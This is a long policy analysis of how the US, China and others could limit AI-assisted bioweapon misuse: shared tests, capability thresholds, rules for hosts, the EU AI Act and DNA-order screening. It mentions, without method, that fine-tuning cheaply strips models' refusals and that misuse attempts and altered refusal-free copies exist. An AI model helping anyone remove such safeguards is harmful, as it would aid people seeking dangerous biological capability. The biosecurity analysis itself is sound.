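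If an agreement covered alerts about attempted misuse, American and Chinese companies would have to pass evidence of it to their own governments. Anthropic published five such cases involving biology in September, and Google has reported one user who tried to create a guide to developing a bioweapon. Chinese rules already require companies to report users who break the law. Alerts could help when a user moves from one service to another. Anthropic banned a platform in one case, and if that platform then sent its biology questions to a Chinese company's service, an alert would have let that company search its logs.

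The channel could also carry warnings about published models. If researchers found that someone had trained a copy of Qwen or gpt-oss on dangerous biology and uploaded it, the governments could ask Hugging Face and ModelScope, Alibaba's equivalent platform, to take it down. The channel would not catch altered copies that people run privately, because no company has logs of their use.

Neither government can verify that the other is reporting everything, and either could keep quiet about an incident that embarrassed one of its leading companies. Alerts would also be awkward if the suspects worked for a state. One of Anthropic's cases involved a military research institute in an unnamed country. If the institute had belonged to either government, a warning through the channel would have alerted the sponsor of the work. Incident reporting therefore suits cases in which both governments regard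 the attackers as enemies.

Channels also fail when officials choose not to use them. After the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) argue in *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit* that the two governments should get used to talking before an emergency. Exchanging biology test results would give their experts something routine to discuss.

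### Which objections defeat which terms

The case against pursuing an agreement rests on four facts. People already have copies of permissive models such as DeepSeek-V3.1, and users can cheaply remove a model's refusals. An agreement would not bind developers in other countries, such as Mistral in France. Biological arms control also has a poor record of verification. Goldsmith points out that the Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, has no provisions for verifying compliance, and that past violations have gone unpunished. The Soviet Union ran a vast secret weapons programme after ratifying the convention.

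| Term | Models already published | Changes that users make | Developers elsewhere | Weak verification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared test | Little effect | Defeat refusal scores but not ability scores | Little effect | Serious only for closed models |
| Capability threshold | Defeat a line at or below today's level | Little effect if the test measures ability | Erode it over time | Serious only for closed models |
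| Data removal | Weaken it | Weaken it, because restoring knowledge is cheap | Erode it over time | Moderate, since testers can check the result |
| Staged release | Little effect | End its protection at publication | Little effect | Slight, because dates are public |
| Incident reporting | Little effect | Hide misuse on private machines | Leave gaps | Defeats any claim that reports are complete |

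Fine-tuning can remove a model's refusals, and this weakens an agreement most if it scores models by how often they refuse. Such an agreement would still help with hosted copies, which most people use, but it would not stop someone who can fine-tune a downloaded model. A threshold based on capability would avoid this problem by keeping the most capable models' weights from being published.

A threshold would withhold only the help that a future model could give beyond what existing models already provide. That help could still matter, because later models may get people past the steps at which participants in Hong and colleagues' laboratory trial failed.

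For now, a US–China agreement could delay public access to more capable open-weight models even if other countries did not join. The strongest open-weight models of autumn 2026 came from Xiaomi, Moonshot, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Reflection, all Chinese or American companies. Mistral's best open model is well behind them. If the Chinese and American companies stopped at an agreed capability limit, the public would have to wait for a developer elsewhere to reach it. Nobody has measured how long that would take, and the wait gets shorter every year as training gets cheaper. But safeguards on closed American models also only delay access to dangerous capabilities.

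The two governments also have better reasons to keep such an agreement than companies would have for making one. Unlike a company, a government is responsible for a population that a pandemic would reach. Both governments also have reason to fear terrorists, whom Beijing has named as a danger in its AI Safety Governance Framework and its proposed export controls.

A government that let its companies publish models useful to amateur bioweapon makers would put its own citizens at risk and gain no military advantage over its rival, whereas cheating on most arms control agreements does give one side an advantage if the other complies. The incentive to allow such models is commercial, because open models win users and influence abroad, and officials in Beijing have so far judged those benefits worth the risk. An agreement could change that judgment if it held American companies to the same limits,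 because Chinese companies would then lose less ground to them. It would not remove the advantage that closed American models have.

A threshold based on ability, with a shared test and a month's delay to run it, is least vulnerable to these four objections. It would also be the hardest to negotiate, because it could stop Chinese companies from releasing their best models. Exchanging test methods would require almost no concessions, which may be why Bessent expects it.

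### What a shared test reveals

Governments that agree on a test of dangerous biology must tell each other what they consider dangerous. A good set of questions shows which steps experts think a novice would find hardest, and a list of current models' wrong answers shows which gaps remain. SecureBio already withholds the topic that most models fail to refuse. American and Chinese officials would probably be equally hesitant to share such information with each other. The questions could also leak, which would help the people the test is meant to stop.

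Test designers can reduce this danger by leaving out explicitly hazardous material, as the Virology Capabilities Test does. A laboratory in a country that both sides trust, perhaps Singapore, could hold the more sensitive questions, run them on models from both countries and report only the scores. Both governments would still have to accept scores without seeing the questions, which neither is used to doing.

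The other obstacle is suspicion. In the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Trump-Xi Summit*, published during Xi's September visit, biological policy specialist Nathan Paxton argues that because biological tools are dual-use, observers can learn almost nothing about an owner's intentions from the fact that it has them, so leaders rely on their impressions of a rival. The political scientist Robert Jervis found that leaders tend to assume the worst and that suspicion in one area spreads to others.

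Paxton applies this to AI. American politicians and executives want to keep China from sharing in their country's AI gains, while some of them also warn that the technology has a 10 to 25 percent chance of ending humanity. Chinese leaders who hear both messages could see their exclusion as a threat. They might then reconsider whether the United States wants biological weapons and prepare accordingly, which would alarm Washington. This is a security dilemma, in which one country's defensive steps look aggressive to another.

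Safeguards can be read the same way. When an American company refuses a virology question from the public but answers it for approved laboratories at home, the company sees this as protection against terrorists, but a Chinese official could see a country reserving a military capability for itself. Anthropic's ban on a platform that served life scientists in countries where Anthropic offers no service could look the same to that official. Americans could be equally suspicious if China decided to keep its best models at home, as officials in Beijing reportedly discussed in July.

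Paxton cites no Chinese official who has interpreted American safeguards this way, so the danger he describes may not have materialised. Still, the mistrust he describes exists. The White House has a web page titled "Lab Leak: The True Origins of Covid-19", and Chinese officials have suggested that the virus came from a US Army laboratory. After Shenzhen, Bessent praised the military agreement and also said that a technological lead was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. His government had tightened limits on China's access to advanced chips three days before the leaders met.

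An agreement could give each country less reason to suspect the other if it applied the same capability threshold to both countries' open-weight models and let verified scientists from both use closed models. American companies would find the second condition difficult. Anthropic does not offer Claude in China, and even if a Chinese virologist convinced an American company that their purpose was legitimate, the US government may object to granting access.

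## What the United States and others can do without an agreement

The United States can decide without China's agreement which models its agencies may use and what American cloud companies must do before offering a model. These rules mostly affect people who use a model through a company, and someone who has already downloaded GLM-5.2 can ignore them. Rules on laboratory materials can affect that person too, because they apply regardless of which model someone used for advice.

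### Limits on who may use Chinese models

The US Defense Department and other agencies already ban Chinese models from government systems, and some state attorneys general want Congress to extend the ban to all government devices, according to Tech Policy Press' *How the US and China Can Step Back*.

In April 2026, two committees of the U.S. House of Representatives began investigating how Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the Cursor programming tool, use Chinese open-weight models. They published their findings on 20 November in *China is Trying to Get U.S. Companies Addicted to Chinese AI Models* (2026), from the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party. The committees found that American companies use these models widely, that much of the use is hard to track, and that the United States has no open-weight alternative that competes on price and performance. They compare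 the situation to that of Huawei and ZTE, whose cheap network equipment Congress later set aside $5 billion to replace.

The main findings in the House Homeland Security Committee's text concern commercial dependence, copying and security, not biological misuse. Its clearest case of harm is a series of break-ins at South Korean banks in the autumn, in which the attacker reportedly used a Chinese hacking tool running on a DeepSeek model.

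*US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) summarises the 12 recommendations, which include a standard for recording where a model came from, an "AI bill of materials" listing the models inside a product, and a bar on Chinese models in federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure. These rules would apply to contractors and power companies, but not to someone planning to misuse a model for biology, who needs no federal contract.

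The Trump administration has considered a milder step, requiring companies to state on their websites that they use Chinese models. *Donald Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*, a Reuters story published in the Jerusalem Post on 18 November, describes the idea as a way to discourage use without new restrictions. It too would affect only businesses with a reputation to protect.

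The recommendation for an American open-weight initiative is the most likely to affect biological misuse. The two committee chairmen asked Trump to give American developers access to federal computing and to have agencies use their models, according to The Jerusalem Post's *US Republicans urge Donald Trump to boost AI to counter China models*. In Reflection AI's tests, Meta's Muse Glimmer, an existing American model, refused more than twice as many of BioTIER's dangerous prompts as any Chinese model. If businesses and hosts switched to such models, their users would meet more refusals. However, a subsidy for stronger open-weight models would also help people who can fine-tune refusals away. Congress could reduce that danger by offering the computing only to developers that filter dangerous biology out of their training data.

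### Testing Chinese models within three days

In *Red Lines*, a June report for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, Remler (2026) proposes that the Commerce Department publish a risk assessment of every major Chinese model within 72 hours of its release. The department would name in advance at least seven developers to cover and share any classified findings with other agencies within 96 hours. Remler asks Congress for at least $10–20 million a year for the work.

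CAISI took 22 days to finish its assessment of GLM-5.2, so finishing in three days would be a large change. But many developers publish weights on launch day, and even a three-day assessment would then come after the first downloads. It would help hosts and companies still deciding whether to offer a model, but it would not stop a person who already wanted the model from getting it.

The minimum set of tests that Remler proposes covers agent hijacking, jailbreaks and censorship, as CAISI's 2025 reports did, but not biology. CAISI could add BioTIER and the virology questions without missing the deadline, because both run automatically. More sensitive biology tests would fit better in the classified programme that Remler also proposes at the Energy Department's national laboratories, where testers would not have to publish what a model got right.

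Remler also argues that officials should measure what Chinese models can do instead of how far they trail American ones. This suits biology well because a model that can get a novice past a difficult laboratory step is just as useful to that novice when a better American model exists.

### Restricting Chinese models or regulating all capable ones

Remler, a former State Department official, set out a sequence of testing, standards and restrictions in Just Security in August. NIST would first write standards for a trustworthy model. NIST can't make its standards binding, but its guidance on protecting sensitive government information was voluntary at first and later became a condition of defence contracts. The Commerce Department could then use its powers over foreign technology in American supply chains to stop companies from hosting certain Chinese models or sending requests to services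 in China.

There are two precedents. In June 2024 the department banned products from one company, the Russian antivirus maker Kaspersky, because Russian law could force it to help the intelligence services. In January 2025 it restricted a whole category, technology from suppliers under Chinese or Russian control for use in internet-connected cars. Remler opposes an immediate ban on Chinese models because it could not recall downloaded weights and would look arbitrary without published evidence.

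Just Security's *Regulate, Don’t Ban, Chinese AI Models* argues for applying one rule to every capable model, whatever its origin. Developers would have to pass tests for cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control before entering the American market, and could lose access if later tests found a flaw. CAISI and a network of approved auditors could run the tests, or an industry body like the one that oversees American stockbrokers could do so. Similarly, China already requires foreign and domestic developers to satisfy its internet regulator before they serve the Chinese public.

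The case for treating all models alike is stronger for biological misuse. Some of Remler's concerns, such as censorship and ties to Chinese security services, depend on where a model comes from, but biological safeguards do not. A ban on Chinese models alone would also leave Mistral's permissive models available.

The market-access rule would be hard to design because it is unclear what test an open-weight model should have to pass. Testing whether a model refuses harmful requests would show little, because users can remove the refusals. Testing its biological ability might fail the strongest American open-weight models along with the Chinese ones. Tech Policy Press' *US Government’s AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* argues that publishing weights is a business decision and should not excuse a developer from reducing risk, but reducing biological risk may require not publishing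 the weights.

Either rule would mainly reach people who use American services or download from American platforms. Anyone could still get the same file from a foreign site. Before the current models existed, the US telecommunications agency NTIA warned in *Policy Approaches* that American limits on weights would leave the risk in place if other countries with capable developers did not adopt similar ones. It also noted an argument that publishing weights is speech protected by the First Amendment.

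The Counterfactual's *Uncensorable, Unmonitorable, Uncontrollable* (2026) sorts American responses to biological risk from open-weight models into four levels. All but the fourth would apply only if the government concluded, for example from standard tests of dual-use ability, that the risk was unacceptable. This condition addresses the complaint that restrictions lack evidence. But the government may reach that conclusion only after a model's weights are public, so the measures would work better against the next release than against the one that triggered them.

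### Duties on hosts and distributors

Companies that host models are the easiest to regulate because they have offices, customers and logs. Remler proposes guidelines for American companies that host, distribute or manage access to models from countries the US government treats as adversaries. Before offering a model, these companies would test it for several weaknesses, including poor guardrails against misuse, and publish the results.

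Major providers now do little testing of Chinese models. According to Remler, Microsoft is the only one that has publicly claimed to have tested a particular Chinese model, DeepSeek-R1. Microsoft's documentation now states that models it does not sell directly "have not been evaluated by Microsoft" and leaves the safety evaluation to the customer.

Publishing test results would inform customers but would not protect anyone from a permissive model. Requiring hosts to run a classifier would do more, and guardrails helped DeepSeek V4 Pro most in biology in Concordia AI's tests. A national rule would also stop users from switching to a laxer host in the same country, though they could still switch to one abroad.

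The duty would have to be narrow, because hosts that blocked as much routine research as the strictest American services do would push biologists towards running models themselves. It could require hosts to block catastrophic requests from everyone but let them answer dual-use questions from verified researchers.

Distributors such as Hugging Face have fewer options because they supply a file and never see the questions. They could remove the thousands of copies that people have altered to strip out refusals, but this would hinder only people who can't fine-tune a permissive model themselves. Companies that rent out bare servers also can't easily see what a customer runs, but they can check who the customer is, and that record would help investigators later.

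### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act covers any company that puts a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the company is based, so it applies to DeepSeek and Moonshot. The Act exempts developers of freely licensed open-weight models from some paperwork, unless the model poses "systemic risk". It presumes this risk when training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations, and the European Commission can designate other models based on their abilities or reach.

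*Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act*, an October 2026 report from the research organisation GovAI, explains that developers of these models must assess and reduce biological risks. A voluntary Code of Practice describes how. No Chinese developer was among the signers the European Commission listed in August 2025, but companies that don't sign must meet the same duties in another way, and the Commission uses the code to judge whether they have.

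Concordia's report on V4 Pro has "systemic risk" in its title and covers subjects that closely match the dangers named in the code. DeepSeek may have commissioned it partly with European law in mind, although the match is only circumstantial evidence.

GovAI finds that the rules let developers choose their own methods and baselines, so regulators struggle to compare biological tests from different companies. Regulators also see little of what companies do after a worrying result. GovAI recommends a standard format for reporting uplift, a specified response for each level of ability, and monitoring after release, though monitoring is impossible for downloaded copies.

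Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. It can also order a company to withdraw a model from the market. These penalties give Chinese companies with European customers a reason to test before release, and any improvement in the published model would benefit users everywhere. They matter less to companies with no European business. The Act also does little about people who alter a model. Under the Commission's guidance, someone who modifies a model generally takes on a developer's duties only after using about a third of the original training computation, and removing a model's refusals takes a tiny fraction of that.

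### Screening orders for synthetic DNA

Most ways of engineering a dangerous virus require DNA that a company has made to order. *How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain* (2026), from the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, calls these orders the best point to intervene. IFP and its partners compared them with more than 200 other points, including pipettes and biosafety cabinets. Unlike a pipette order, a DNA order shows the supplier what the buyer wants to build as well as who the buyer is.

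To screen an order, the supplier uses software to compare the sequence with those of dangerous pathogens and toxins, and checks that the customer is a real researcher with a plausible need. It can then refuse the order and report it. The software is cheap or free. The customer check costs more, though IFP cites a study in which AI assistance cut the cost from $14.04 per customer to $1.18 with no loss of accuracy.

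A group of leading suppliers has screened orders voluntarily for more than a decade, but others check poorly or not at all. IFP staff ordered a short fragment of the Ebola genome to a shared office, and the supplier asked no questions. Suppliers have little commercial reason to do better, because screening costs them money and mostly benefits other people.

CSIS's *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism* expects that screening against fixed lists will, over time, fail to detect AI-designed agents. Chinese models may make this worse, since Kimi K3 did best in Reflection's run of ABC-Bench's screening task. IFP considers this problem less urgent while many suppliers don't screen at all.

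In IFP's modelling, raising the share of suppliers that screen from 10% to 20% adds almost no protection against an attacker, but protection improves rapidly once the share passes 50–60%. IFP's target for 2030 is for more than 80% of suppliers to screen, with 90% of suppliers recognising dangerous sequences in realistic tests. At those levels, screening would catch an attacker's order from a randomly chosen supplier about 72% of the time (0.8 × 0.9).

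The weakest-link problem is less severe for DNA than for language models, because a buyer must give a name and an address, and a suspicious order may start an investigation. That risk deters attackers only if they can't tell which suppliers screen, so IFP advises against publishing lists of those that do. It compares this to LoJack, a hidden tracking device for cars. Thefts fell sharply in cities where fewer than 2% of cars had one, because thieves couldn't tell which cars did.

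| Jurisdiction | Share of gene-length DNA suppliers | Legal state in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 25% | Conditions on federally funded research, and a bill in Congress to require screening |
| China | 33% | Some suppliers screen voluntarily, with no apparent general duty |
| European Union | 11% | Screening provisions in the proposed Biotech Act |
| United Kingdom | Not given | Mandatory screening is a stated priority |

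Harvard's Belfer Center notes that the American rules improve screening for federally funded research but do not bind every supplier. The bipartisan Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act was still pending in June and will lapse if it does not pass before the current Congress ends in January 2027. China's 2021 biosecurity law requires buyers to register listed equipment and biological agents and bars individuals from buying them, but it does not require DNA suppliers to screen every order.

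A third of the suppliers are Chinese, so if every supplier elsewhere screened and none in China did, coverage would reach only 67%, which would help but fall short of IFP's target. Import controls and purchasing rules could close part of the gap without Beijing's consent. A German supplier told IFP it had adopted a better screening tool because its customers wanted to stay eligible for American research grants. The same pressure could work on Chinese suppliers that sell abroad.

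Screening would miss people who don't need to order DNA, such as those working with natural samples, and people who buy benchtop machines that make DNA. IFP knows of no one who works full-time on securing those machines. A scientist at a recognised institute, like those in Anthropic's cases, would probably pass a customer check. The Counterfactual describes an illegal laboratory that police and the FBI raided in Las Vegas in January 2026. It was linked to one that officials had found in California three years earlier, which held thousands of vials of biological material, so inspecting laboratories would also help.

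### What these measures cost

DNA screening places little burden on legitimate users. IFP cites an estimate that mandatory screening in Britain would return £3.50 in avoided harm for every £1 spent. Restrictions on open-weight models burden users much more, because they take away tools that people already use. When Hugging Face was attacked in the summer, it turned to GLM-5.2, a downloadable model, and ran it on its own machines. A ban that covered self-hosting would have made that illegal, and one that covered only hosting providers would have hurt smaller organisations that can't afford the hardware to run models themselves.

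In July, 179 companies signed a letter against restrictions on open-weight models, and OpenAI, Google, SpaceX and Amazon signed later. The letter, as quoted in CEPA's *America's AI Advantage Depends on Competition and Compute*, argues that closed models can also fail or leak, and that outsiders can examine open ones and find their flaws. Much of the research on safeguards depends on access to open weights. O'Brien and colleagues could test their filtered models only because they held the weights, and Concordia would have struggled to test V4 Pro with its guardrails removed if DeepSeek had kept the model closed. The signers also have a commercial interest, since cheap models lower their costs.

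An Atlantic Council article calls a categorical American ban on Chinese models imprudent and short-sighted. Hsu's *China's AI Has Winning Formula. America, Don't Panic* warns against answering possible Chinese export limits with a ban. If Beijing kept its best models at home, American researchers would lose access to future releases anyway, and a ban would only cut them off from older models that attackers would already have.

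The essay *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released* estimates that publishing the weights of models more dangerous than today's would cause expected damage of $100 billion to $1 trillion a year. Since it values a life at $1 million to $10 million, that implies about 100,000 expected deaths a year. To offset this damage, publishing the weights would have to raise economic output by roughly 0.1% to 1%, which the essay considers unlikely. The estimate assumes that keeping the weights private would remove most of the danger, which would not be true if only American companies did so. Effective DNA screening would lower the expected deaths whether or not developers in other countries kept their weights private.
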